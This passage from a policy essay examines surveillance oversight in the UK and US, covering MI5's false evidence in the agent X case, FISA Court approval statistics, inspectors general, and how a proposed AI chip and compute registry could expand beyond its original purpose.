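The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* identifies three false statements in the final version. Two came from MI5's assurances. The third was IPCO's claim that the journalist's witness statement confirmed there had been no disclosure, when the statement did not confirm this. IPCO told the BBC that the claim was its own interpretation, based on what it knew then. Its inspectors could have asked the journalist, who had been on the calls and later had a recording that proved what the officer had said.

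MI5 apologized to the courts after the BBC challenged its evidence in late 2024. The judge learned of IPCO's report only because he had forced MI5 to hand over another secret document that mentioned it. In July 2025 the High Court recommended a new investigation under IPCO, and the Prime Minister ordered one in September, according to IPCO's *Agent X Investigation*.

Leveson's deputy, John Goldring, led the investigation. IPCO was in an awkward position because it had itself accepted the false evidence it was investigating. But it also had the power to see MI5's files and a strong reason to find out how MI5 had misled it. In December 2025, IPCO's *Agent X Progress update to The Rt Hon. Lord Hermer KC* called it "surprising" that relevant material was still turning up more than three years after the first inspection.

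Goldring's findings, published in July 2026, were much harsher than MI5's internal review, which had blamed mistakes and poor memories. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), the officer who spoke to the journalist knew throughout what he had done and failed to report it. Others at MI5 also knew but let the false account stand. Leveson wrote that "failings of candour undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

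LBC's *MI5 under scrutiny after report finds 'serious failings'* reports that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised to strengthen her own oversight of MI5. MI5 accepted the findings "without reservation" in September, according to JNS's *Britain’s MI5 security agency admits officers gave false evidence*. The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) reports that the High Court decided on November 3 that neither MI5 nor its staff would face contempt proceedings.

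The inspectors based their finding on MI5's own records, but IPCO then accepted MI5's denial over the finding. IPCO could have kept the finding and printed the denial beside it.

### Journalists in Northern Ireland

In December 2024 the tribunal ruled against the Police Service of Northern Ireland for spying on two journalists, Trevor Birney and Barry McCaffrey. They had used a leaked official document in a film about the 1994 murders of six men in a pub in Loughinisland. Police arrested them in August 2018 and then put an official under surveillance, hoping to catch their source. The tribunal quashed the chief constable's authorization for this operation and awarded each journalist £4,000. This was a stronger remedy than the tribunal had given in the case about MI5's data stores, but the operation had ended years earlier.

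The double lock didn't apply because the police were using directed surveillance, which means covertly watching people anywhere except inside their homes and private vehicles. Senior police officers can authorize this themselves, and IPCO's inspectors see a selection of the files later. The case came before the tribunal because the journalists complained. They knew they had something to complain about because the police had arrested them, but few surveillance targets get such a clear sign.

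The chapter on the year's main litigation in IPCO's annual report for 2024 doesn't mention this judgment. IPCO reports that its inspections that year found no concerns about the handling of journalistic material obtained with powers other than those for communications data. That finding is compatible with the judgment, since the operation took place in 2018, but a reader who relied on the annual report wouldn't learn that the police had unlawfully tried to identify a source.

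Journalists have better protection when officials want communications data to identify a source. A Judicial Commissioner must first find an overriding public interest. In one 2024 case, an anonymous caller had told a regional newspaper where two explosive devices were. The police requested data on an hour of the paper's incoming calls, which might have included calls from ordinary sources, and the commissioner approved. Commissioners refused none of these requests that year, though the examples IPCO describes were fairly strong cases for approval.

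### The order to Apple

A technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the ability to comply with future warrants. A minister can issue one only if a Judicial Commissioner approves it, and the company must not reveal that it exists. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office had given Apple a notice that would have required access to users' encrypted backups anywhere in the world. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers and challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal.

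The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret. On April 7, 2025, the tribunal allowed publication of the bare facts. In August, the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October, however, the Financial Times reported a new order limited to British users.

The judge's approval offered Apple's customers little visible protection, because nobody outside could read the reasons for it. An ordinary warrant, like the one for the man in Leeds, requires a commissioner to weigh one person's privacy against a specific threat. Apple's notice was broader, because the commissioner had to weigh the security of a very large number of people, most of whom no agency would ever investigate.

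IPCO welcomed the tribunal's decision to disclose the case, but objected to journalists' use of the word "backdoor". It made the correct and important point that a notice gives an agency no data, since the agency must still get separate permission each time it wants some. But separate permission doesn't address critics' main worry, that criminals and foreign spies could exploit any weakness Apple built for the British government. While the tribunal was still hearing the case, IPCO also argued publicly for a power whose use its own judges approve, which was unwise.

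Since October 2024, such notices have needed renewal every two years, so a judge has to reconsider them. Before that, an old notice whose details didn't change might never have come back to IPCO.

### The 2024 act and the gaps that remain

The two-year rule came from the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, which also loosened the rules on some bulk personal datasets. Under the 2016 act, an intelligence agency needed a double-lock warrant to keep any such dataset, even an archive of published news articles. The head of the agency, rather than a minister, can now authorize a dataset with a Judicial Commissioner's approval if people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The commissioner can also approve a whole category of these datasets, and the agency can then add datasets of that kind without asking again.

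This saves work on harmless material, but it makes the definition of each category very important. The agencies showed IPCO some draft categories shortly before the system began, and IPCO had concerns about the definitions.

IPCO also disagreed in part with the government's draft code of practice, which suggested that using data to build and test machine-learning models might count in favor of the lighter rules. IPCO agreed that the intended use matters, but noted that some models might count against applying those rules. For example, a collection of public photographs may look harmless until an agency uses it to train a facial recognition system.

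The act also created a new warrant for datasets that an agency examines while a company or other outside body holds them. These warrants require the full double lock. IPCO expects them to be difficult to supervise, because the agency often won't know exactly what the dataset contains. An audit trail may be impossible, or may reveal the agency's targets to the outside body.

Leveson's list of problems that the 2024 act left unsolved includes several gaps in the law:

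- GCHQ sometimes receives legally privileged material from foreign agencies. It voluntarily asks a Judicial Commissioner about keeping it, as it must with material from its own warrants, but no law requires this.
- An intelligence agency doesn't have to tell the data-protection regulator about a serious data breach if the breach also counts as an error under the 2016 act. IPCO would learn of the breach but can't enforce data-protection law.
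- The definition of communications data is still unclear, for instance on whether it covers electronic payments.

He has also questioned how the agencies describe the purposes of bulk surveillance. Each bulk warrant must list the "operational purposes" for which staff may examine the data. The agencies include the full range of purposes in the vast majority of warrants, and they have never asked to modify one. IPCO accepts that they may need broad purposes to respond quickly to a crisis, but it suspects that some descriptions are too general.

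This part of IPCO's work bears most directly on mission expansion. If a purpose is broad enough, an agency can find new uses for its data without breaking a rule or asking a judge. A list of purposes that never needs changing is therefore a warning sign, even if all the warrants containing it meet the legal test, as IPCO found they did in 2024.

The 2024 act made IPCO itself harder to examine by giving information from or relating to it an absolute exemption from freedom-of-information requests. Leveson has said he still intends to be as open as he can, but his successors could choose to be less open.

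### What thirteen refusals mean

Judicial Commissioners refused about 0.2 percent of the requests they considered in 2024. IPCO attributes the general standard of applications to officials' good understanding of the law. This is plausible, because lawyers and officials check an application before a minister sees it, and agencies learn from earlier refusals. The Commissioners also asked for more information in 93 cases, most of which they approved after the agency explained or revised its request. Counting only final refusals therefore leaves out some of the Commissioners' influence, as it does with the FISA Court.

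Even so, the refusals and requests for information together make up at most 1.5 percent of the decisions. Critics of the double lock see this low rate as a sign that the judges defer to ministers, because they review ministers' decisions on national security and hear no opposing lawyer. Some of the deference may also come from a lack of time. In October 2024 IPCO cut its Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13 and their working year from 90 days to 80, which reduced the total from 1,350 days to 1,040. At the 2024 workload, each commissioner would have to make about seven decisions per working day, even with no time spent on inspections. IPCO says the cut didn't reduce the service.

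Careful applicants and timid judges would both produce a low refusal rate, so the rate can't settle the argument. IPCO's conduct in disputes is better evidence, and it is mixed. Leveson forced the Foreign Office to hand over its documents and rejected the agencies' view of voluntary disclosure, but he gave way to MI5 over agent X. In the data-store case, a stricter judge given the same papers would probably also have approved the warrants, because nothing in the papers showed that MI5 had lost control of its data.

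IPCO could make the question easier to answer by publishing in how many of the 93 cases its judicial commissioners narrowed the warrant, reduced the number of people it covered or removed a proposed method before approval. It could also ask a second commissioner to decide a random sample of applications without seeing the first one's decision. Frequent disagreement would show that approval depended on which commissioner decided the application, though rare disagreement, even on difficult cases, would not prove that the low refusal rate reflected good applications.

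## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In six of the seven cases, the delay after an overseer noticed the practice was longer than the delay before.

| Case | Start | First detection | Who detected it | Years to detection | Years from detection to correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk phone records (US) | October 2001 | August 2002 | NSA inspector general | 0.8 | 13.3 | Ended |
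| "About" collection (US) | 2008 | May 2011 | FISA Court, told by the government | 2.7 | 6.0 | Ended |
| FBI searches for Americans | About 2016 | About 2016 | Justice Department auditors | Under 1 | About 8 | Narrowed |
| FBI exigent letters | March 2003 | Late 2004 | FBI lawyers outside the unit | About 1.7 | About 2.3 | Ended |
| Dismissal of overseers (US) | January 2025 | January 2025 | The people dismissed | 0 | None after almost 2 | Unresolved |
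| Bulk phone and internet records (UK) | 1998 | 2004 | Interception commissioner | About 6 | About 12 | Legalized |
| MI5 data stores (UK) | Late 2014 | February 2019 | IPCO, told by MI5 | About 4.2 | 0.2 | Ended, but MI5 kept the data |

The count begins when the practice began, even if it was legal then. For detection, the table includes only outsiders with a duty to check the unit's work, not lawyers who helped set up a program or companies that supplied the data. The correction date is when the practice ended or, if it didn't end, when a new law narrowed or permitted it.

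These choices matter a good deal for the phone records. Counted only from the FISA Court's order of May 2006, the collection ran for nine and a half years with the court's full knowledge. The alert list inside that program broke the court's rules for 2.7 years before the Justice Department's lawyers noticed, but the NSA then shut it down within weeks.

Some other entries are approximate or hard to compare. The eight years for FBI searches run to the 2024 law, though the biggest drop in searches came in late 2021. For MI5, April 2019 is the end of the period the tribunal found unlawful, but repairs to the systems continued after that. MI5 was also breaking rules rather than widening a purpose. The dismissals removed overseers but didn't directly change any surveillance. The table can't include undetected expansions, so the typical delay is probably longer than these figures suggest.

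### Who noticed first

In five of the seven cases, the first overseer to find out either worked inside the agency or its parent department, or learned from the agency or its lawyers. In the British bulk-data case, the commissioner was advising on the practice by 2004, so officials had presumably told him about it. This is unsurprising because insiders have the logs and know what the equipment does, but it means that most of these detections depended on the candor of the people under review.

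The public usually found out much later and by other means. The Snowden leak came almost eleven years after the NSA inspector general learned of the phone-records program. In Britain, the government's admission came about eleven years after the commissioner's advice.

In 2023, IPCO discovered that companies were voluntarily giving data to MI5. This case breaks the pattern because MI5 hadn't seen anything to report. An outsider who can read the files can evidently find a practice that insiders consider normal.

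### Limits and purposes

Judges were much better at enforcing a limit they had set than at asking whether the surveillance should exist. Judge Walton took away the NSA's right to choose which phone numbers to search for but let it keep collecting everyone's records. Judge Bates rejected the NSA's rules for handling bundled messages but accepted that it would keep collecting them. In 2018 the British tribunal ruled that many of the Foreign Secretary's directions were unlawful because they let GCHQ choose the data, but found that GCHQ had needed the data.

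It is harder for a judge to question a surveillance program's purpose than to enforce a limit on it, partly because of the information she has. She can enforce a limit by comparing a written rule with a report of what happened, but to question the purpose she needs to know what the program has achieved and what else might have worked. The agency that wants to keep the program has most of that information.

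The federal appeals court in New York did reject the purpose of the phone-records program in 2015. By then it had an opposing party, a published order and the privacy board's review of the successes the government claimed. The FBI searches are also an exception, because the surveillance court struggled for years even to enforce its own limits.

### What publicity did

The phone-records program continued for almost eleven years while it was known only in secret, then ended less than two and a half years after the leak. The FBI's own lawyers had known about exigent letters since 2004, but the FBI banned the letters only when the inspector general published his findings. In Britain, Parliament passed a new law a year after the government admitted to the bulk collection, but it allowed the collection to continue. Publicity seems to have forced governments to decide openly whether to continue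 these practices, but not to have determined what they decided.

"About" collection is an exception, because publicity didn't end it. Bates's opinion became public in August 2013, but the NSA continued the collection for more than three and a half years. It stopped because its analysts kept breaking the ban on searching the data for Americans, and the court, which was dealing with the problem in secret, could refuse the yearly certification.

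### Legalization

The table marks only the British bulk-data case as legalized, but other cases also included some legalization. The FISA Court's 2006 order gave a legal basis to phone-records collection that had run for more than four years on the president's authorization. After the exigent letters ended, the Justice Department adopted a secret legal opinion that the FBI could have obtained some of the records anyway.

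Legalizing a surveillance practice after the fact can improve oversight. British agencies, for example, now need a judge's approval for bulk collection that a minister used to order alone. But officials who expect a practice to be legalized later have less reason to obey the current law.

Congress did the opposite with "about" collection, but it was easier to prohibit something that the NSA had already given up.

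### The "rubber stamp" dispute

Critics of the FISA Court often point to how rarely it refuses the government. The Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that it filed 254 final applications for wiretaps and searches in 2025. It requested electronic surveillance in 250 of them, and the court approved collection in all 250, modifying eight of the orders.

The courts' own count looks quite different because it starts from the government's drafts. The 2025 figures below come from the same letter, and the 2024 figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. They cover wiretaps and searches, not Section 702.

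| Result | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |
| Total | 307 | 257 |

By this count, the judges changed or refused at least part of 100 proposals in 2025, or 39 percent, up from 26 percent the year before. The rise could be due to stricter judges or weaker proposals.

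A "modification" can be minor, such as an extra reporting requirement, or it can shorten the surveillance or change whom it covers. The figure leaves out cases where a judge's questions led the government to add facts to its application without changing the proposed order. A "denial" includes a draft that the government dropped after learning that the judge would refuse it.

The two counts have disagreed for a long time. Lawfare reports that the government made 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance in 2013, and that the court denied none and modified 34, or about 2 percent. Walton counted substantive changes in 24.4 percent of the matters before the court during three months of that year.

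In *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, Conor Clarke thinks the approval rate is the wrong thing to argue about. The court denied 11 of 33,900 requests from 1979 to 2012. Applications take time, and losing one embarrasses lawyers who regularly appear before the same judges. These lawyers know what the judges want, so they don't submit hopeless cases.

That alone wouldn't produce a rate of 99.97 percent, because some cases are close. A lawyer whose draft had an 80 percent chance of success would probably file it, and would lose one in five such cases on average. But the FISA Court tells the government how the judge is leaning before the final application, so the lawyer can strengthen the draft or drop it, and the loss never appears in the government's figures.

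Clarke compares the FISA Court's high approval rate with the rates in other proceedings where the judge hears only one side. Between 1968 and 2012, courts approved 99.93 percent of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for warrants for searches that the target would learn about only later. James Carr, a former FISA Court judge, had attributed the court's high rate to the low standard of proof in foreign-intelligence cases. Clarke replies that courts approve criminal wiretaps just as often, even though those requests have to meet a higher standard.

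Clarke takes seriously the objection that the judges in those proceedings are rubber stamps too, but says it would be a criticism of one-sided hearings in general, not of the FISA Court in particular.

The FISA Court's approval rate and the British IPCO's refusal rate can't show whether the judges on either body are timid or careful.

More seriously, an approval rate cannot reveal a mistaken legal premise. The FISA Court approved the phone-records order roughly forty times, about every ninety days for nine and a half years. Each approval relied on a reading of "relevant" that the New York appeals court later rejected. In the statistics, each order covering most of the country's calls counts the same as an order for one company's records. If the judges had refused half of all other applications, the court would have appeared strict, but the phone-records program would have been just as large.

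Approval rates also leave out surveillance that needs no approval. The Department of Justice's letter reports 29,203 requests by national security letter in 2025, none of which had to go to a judge.

Strict judges can also approve the wrong thing if they are given false information. After reading the newly released rulings on the phone records, Shackford, in *Rubber stumped*, considered this a worse problem than rubber-stamping. The case of MI5's data stores supports his view, since IPCO's judges had approved warrants based on assurances that MI5 should never have given.

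### Why overseers who knew left programs running

In *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014), the law professor Margo Schlanger offers an explanation for the long delays after detection. She argues that the reforms of the 1970s filled the intelligence agencies with legal rules and with lawyers to apply them. This helped correct the lawlessness of earlier decades, but it taught officials to ask whether they could legally do something, and hardly anyone had the job of asking whether they should.

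Just Security's *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State* describes how compliance takes up so much attention that little is left for anything else. It found that only two of more than a dozen offices working on compliance or civil liberties had a role in policy. Those two, the privacy board and a new office at the NSA, were also the smallest. Court review also makes a program look legitimate, so its defenders can answer a complaint about policy by pointing out that a judge has approved the program.

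Her account fits the phone-records program well. In 2009 the NSA, the Justice Department and the court spent months fixing the program's compliance problems, and none of them seriously considered ending it. The privacy board's two 2014 reports offer a rough test of her account. The board called the phone-records program illegal, and Congress ended it the next year. The board called the core of Section 702 lawful, and Schlanger observes that this report had little effect. But the board also found Section 702 much more valuable, which would be a good reason to treat the two programs differently.

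The British bulk-data case is harder for her theory to explain. No court supervised the collection by GCHQ and MI5, and the agencies had few detailed rules to comply with, yet the collection continued for eighteen years before Parliament openly debated it. There was too little compliance work to crowd out a debate about policy. Secrecy seems enough to explain the British delay, and it probably explains some of the American delay too.

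"About" collection is also evidence against her argument, because the need to comply with the rules ended it. Strict rules can make a practice so burdensome that officials ask whether they should do it.

Just Security's reply to Schlanger, *The Surveillance State's Legalism Isn't About Morals, It's About Manipulating the Rules*, is less charitable to the agencies. Evidence supports this view too. The NSA claimed that the court's limits applied only to "archived" records, and the FBI collected phone records and produced a legal theory for doing so years later. The two views are compatible, since officials who need only a legal justification have a strong reason to interpret the law too broadly.

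### What inspectors general can achieve

Sinnar's *Protecting Rights from Within?* examines five reviews by inspectors general, including the work on national security letters, to see whether officials inside the executive branch can protect people's rights when courts and Congress are reluctant to. It assesses the reviews on five tasks: making a practice public, identifying what was wrong with it, getting relief for victims, holding officials responsible and changing the rules.

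The best reviews did well at the first two and sometimes led an agency to end an abuse, but they mostly didn't bring relief to victims, consequences for senior officials or real limits on an agency's discretion. The exigent letters fit this pattern closely. The phone companies that accepted them had no reason to report themselves, so the inspector general was about the only person who could have exposed the practice. The FBI ended the practice but kept the low legal standard for ordinary letters.

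Results also depended on whom an inspector general could tell. The NSA's inspector general knew about the bulk phone records in 2002, but the program was secret and ran for another thirteen years. The office's later findings on the search ban had more effect because they eventually reached Judge Collyer, who could refuse the NSA's certification.

Sinnar warned that politicians could undermine inspectors general, and the dismissals of January 2025 support her warning. According to *Undoing Accountability*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, President Trump has removed more inspectors general than all other presidents combined.

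### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished two ways for Congress to oversee agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for problems by inspecting an agency's work. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and steps in when they do. Fire alarms take Congress less effort and direct its attention to problems that bother someone. McCubbins and Schwartz found that Congress mostly relied on them, though *Governing in the Absence of Angels* cites later data showing more patrolling in domestic policy.

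Oversight that relies on people to raise the alarm works only if they can notice the problem. A farmer notices if his subsidy doesn't arrive, but a phone customer can't tell that the NSA has her call records. The people under surveillance were not the first to detect any of the six practices in the table. The two journalists in Northern Ireland did complain successfully, but only after police had arrested them.

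Congress isn't well equipped to patrol in this field either. Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* found that the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had ever worked for an intelligence agency. Voters rarely reward members for learning the subject, and few interest groups can help them. Zegart found that only 4 percent of national interest groups dealt with foreign policy of any kind.

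Patrols by specialists did better. The Justice Department's routine audits detected the FBI's improper searches around the time they began to increase, one of the quickest detections in the table. But the FBI's filter tool left the department's auditors nothing to audit. Auditors who look for violations would also have had nothing to report about the 2006 phone-records order if everyone had followed it.

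The dismissals are the one case in which the alarm worked as intended. Felten and LeBlanc knew at once that they had been dismissed, sued within a month and won in the trial court. The privacy board still has no quorum, because the people who responded to the alarm lacked the power to fix the problem.

Complaints were most useful after people had learned of the surveillance from a leak or an official disclosure, as in the ACLU's lawsuit over the phone records and Privacy International's over the British bulk data.

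## What an AI compute registry would record and how it could widen

Governments might register AI computing power because the most advanced models need so much of it. Regulators often treat 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) as the threshold for a very large training run. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assumes that training uses about 30 percent of that. At this rate, a developer would need about 43,000 chips running for three months to reach 10²⁶ operations.

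Chips are also easier to track than the data and algorithms that go into a model. Nobody can copy a chip, its computing power is easy to measure, and a data center with thousands of chips is hard to hide. A few companies dominate the main stages of production, so a government could learn where most advanced chips had gone by asking a small number of sellers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were high-end AI chips, so a registry could leave out phones and laptops.

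### Three kinds of record

Suppose Alder, an imaginary cloud company, buys 50,000 H100 chips for a data center in Ohio. It rents them to Birch, an AI developer, which spends three months training a chatbot on them. A government could ask for records of the chips, the customer or the model.

| | Chip ownership register | Cloud customer check | Training or model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the record | The chip seller | Alder | Birch |
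| Sample record | 50,000 H100s, with serial numbers; sold to Alder on January 12; installed in Columbus, Ohio | Birch's legal name and owners; 112 million chip-hours from March to early June | Model "Birch-3"; 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations; sources of training data; safety test results |
| What it leaves out | Who uses the chips, and for what | Chips that companies own and use themselves | Chips that aren't training a large model |

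In the chip register that Sastry and colleagues describe, producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of advanced chips, and auditors could check the reports for signs of smuggling. Each chip would need a unique identifier, though engineers haven't settled how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip. Smugglers would find it very hard to evade the register by making unregistered "ghost chips", because so few factories can produce comparable chips.

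The customer checks come from *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who use more than a set amount of computing, much as banks do. The companies already count chip-hours for billing, so they could easily tell who had passed the threshold. They would keep the records and report only customers who fit a "high-risk" profile specified by the government, so the government would never hold a full customer list. Egan and Heim leave open whether the scheme should also cover technology companies that train models on their own chips.

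A model report would reveal the most about a developer's technology. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register their most capable models before release and check the entries twice a year. Each entry would include the model's size, the compute used to train it, its training data and general design, and the developer's security measures. A register of developers could be much simpler, since it might only need to list the companies that a law covers.

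### What exists in December 2026

The United States has no general register of AI chips. The closest thing is probably the monthly reports required by a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Under this rule, sellers need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company is American and the seller files the reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any other end users, the final destination, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date.

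The same rule introduces a form of customer check for data centers abroad. Exporters need a license if they know that their chips are going to a data center that will give companies from China, Russia or about twenty other places more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. To show that they didn't know, exporters must obtain records of the data center's own checks on its customers. Egan and Heim wanted such checks partly to help regulators find developers of dangerous models, but this rule is meant to keep computing power from rival countries.

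The Chip Security Act would go further. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about smuggling (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The text that a House committee approved in March covers only chips that leave the United States. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that Commerce could accept periodic audits instead of location signals.

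Nvidia's trade association had called chip tracking "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since announced that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. Nvidia may therefore build much of the system that would supply a chip register's data before any law requires a register.

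The US federal government no longer requires companies to report large training runs. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to notify the government before such runs and to report very large data centers. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to collect this information every quarter, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the proposal was final. In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers since August 2025 to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations, or after they learn that it will. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order.

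Three American states regulate the developers of large models, and New York is creating a register of these developers. Its RAISE Act requires companies to register if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must register by January 1, 2027, through a website that is already open, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must renew their filings at least every two years, or when ownership changes.

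California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect a year later, require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires outside audits. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares these two laws with New York's and mentions a register only in New York's. As described there, none of the three creates a list of chips. If Birch registered in New York, officials there would know who owned it, but not that its model came from a building in Columbus.

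### Five ways a chip register could widen

Suppose Congress passes a short law creating a chip register to stop smuggling. Sellers must report when they transfer chips to anyone who owns more than 1,000 advanced ones. The law lets Commerce design the form, change the threshold and share records "for national security", and it doesn't limit how long Commerce may keep them. The last column of the table gives the smallest official step that would probably be enough to make each change.

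| Change | Example | Step needed |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Commerce asks for the names of Alder's largest customers | A changed form |
| New agencies | The FBI gets direct access to look for foreign spies | A memo between agencies |
| New purposes | Tax officials use the register to check Alder's returns | A new law |
| Smaller users | The threshold falls from 1,000 chips to 40 | A new regulation |
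| Longer storage and linking | Commerce keeps every record permanently and matches it with electricity use | An internal memo |

If Congress had written the data fields, the agencies, the threshold and the storage period into the law, all five changes would need a new law. Whether the registry can widen without one depends mostly on what the first law leaves to the department. A memo may leave no public trace, but a changed form leaves some, because federal agencies generally have to publish new questions for comment and get approval from the White House budget office.

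**New data.** Once officials know where the chips are, they will want to know what they are used for. Sastry and colleagues move within a page from locating chips to discussing ways to verify how a data center is used without exposing its contents. They warn that crude monitoring would be "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights. Commerce's November rule already includes a small step toward collecting data on use. It exempts computing used only for product or content recommendations, such as an online store's suggestions, but exporters must report the arrangement to Commerce to get the exemption.

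New York's RAISE Act gives a new state office the power to make rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the office can set some requirements without returning to the legislature. The largest developers must submit summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the office's guidance requires these summaries every quarter. Governor Kathy Hochul is also considering additions such as emergency shutdown switches, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

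**New agencies.** The New York office may share those quarterly assessments with other government authorities, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Sharing is sensible if an assessment reveals a danger that the state police or a federal agency could deal with. But because the law allows it from the start, the assessments could reach many agencies without anyone breaking a rule.

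The agency that holds a register may not control how the government uses it. When the Commerce Department announced the November rule, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

**New purposes.** Suppose Alder lowered its property tax by telling its county that it had 30,000 chips, but the register shows 50,000. Using the register to catch Alder would be tempting, partly because few people would object. Under the imagined law, officials would need Congress's permission to use it this way, because tax collection isn't national security.

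It is less clear whether the registry could be used for immigration enforcement. If it lists the staff responsible for each site, immigration officers might use it to choose workplaces to inspect, and a government lawyer could write a memo claiming that foreign workers near advanced chips are a security matter. That claim would be a stretch, but the government's lawyers did persuade the FISA Court that nearly every American's phone records were relevant to terrorism investigations.

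Some misuse would not require a document. An official who has seen Alder's orders could take a job with one of its competitors. Sastry and colleagues warn that even one person moving between a regulator and a company could affect competition or security. A White House aide could ask which companies were expecting large deliveries, then have Commerce delay an export license for a company whose chatbot had embarrassed the president. That company would know about the delay but might never connect it with the register.

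**Smaller users.** Biden's 2023 order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained on biological data, because such models might help someone design a weapon. About 43 H100s could reach that threshold in three months, and a university laboratory might have that many. There was good reason for the lower threshold, but a register designed around it would include scientists as well as the largest technology companies.

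Technical progress would add to the pressure. Each year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so a regulator who wants to keep watching for the same dangerous ability has to lower the threshold. Computing also gets cheaper, so more companies pass the threshold even if it stays the same. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold periodically, and it could go up as well as down. Recent American practice has been mixed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November threshold is less than half the amount companies could have exported without a license as a small order under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce never enforced. But the Diffusion Rule covered far more countries.

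**Longer storage and linking.** The three sample records about Alder and Birch reveal fairly little individually, but together they show that Birch trained a particular model in Columbus with 50,000 chips in about three months. That would help a competitor or a foreign government estimate the cost of building a similar model. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centers there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials with both figures could estimate how heavily a company was using its chips, even if nobody had told them what the chips were for.

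### Widening by interpretation

Commerce has already extended its authority over AI chips without waiting for Congress. It used to advise companies that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules, because the provider didn't ship anything to the customer. It then supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such rentals. Congress hasn't passed the bill, but in November Commerce claimed much of this power anyway. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether existing law allows all of it.

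Commerce also announced a broad reading of an older rule, which requires a license to export advanced chips "for" a company from China or certain other countries. Commerce says the rule covers chips delivered to such a company and also applies when the company is a data center's main remote user. A seller could easily have thought the rule covered only deliveries, but Commerce says it "has never been limited" to them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that Commerce advised companies that had broken the rule under this reading to report themselves.

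The Commerce Department calls its new control "a logical extension" of existing ones. It was responding to a real loophole, since a Chinese company that can't buy 50,000 chips could rent them in Malaysia. But the method resembles the government's use of the word "relevant" to justify collecting phone records. In both cases, officials read a much larger power into a word already in the law. Commerce at least published its interpretation and asked for comments, while the phone records interpretation was secret.

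### The companies and their customers

Unlike the phone customers whose records the NSA collected, Alder would know about the chip register, since it would have to give its supplier the details. It would notice a new question on the form or a lower threshold. It also has lawyers and a trade association that can complain in public, as the chip industry did about the Chip Security Act. But it might not notice that the FBI had access to the register or that Commerce was comparing its records with electricity use.

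Companies could sue, though this may be difficult. The 2018 export-control law exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge agency rules. If Congress put the register under that law, a company would have to argue instead that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. It might also hesitate to sue a department whose licenses it needs.

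Birch is in a weaker position because Alder holds the information about it. If Alder reported Birch as a high-risk customer, Birch might never find out. US law bars banks from telling customers that they have reported them for suspicious activity, and a scheme modeled on banking could easily copy that rule. Birch would then be much like someone whose phone company had received a national security letter. Alder might defend Birch's privacy to keep it as a customer, but Alder would have less at stake than Birch.

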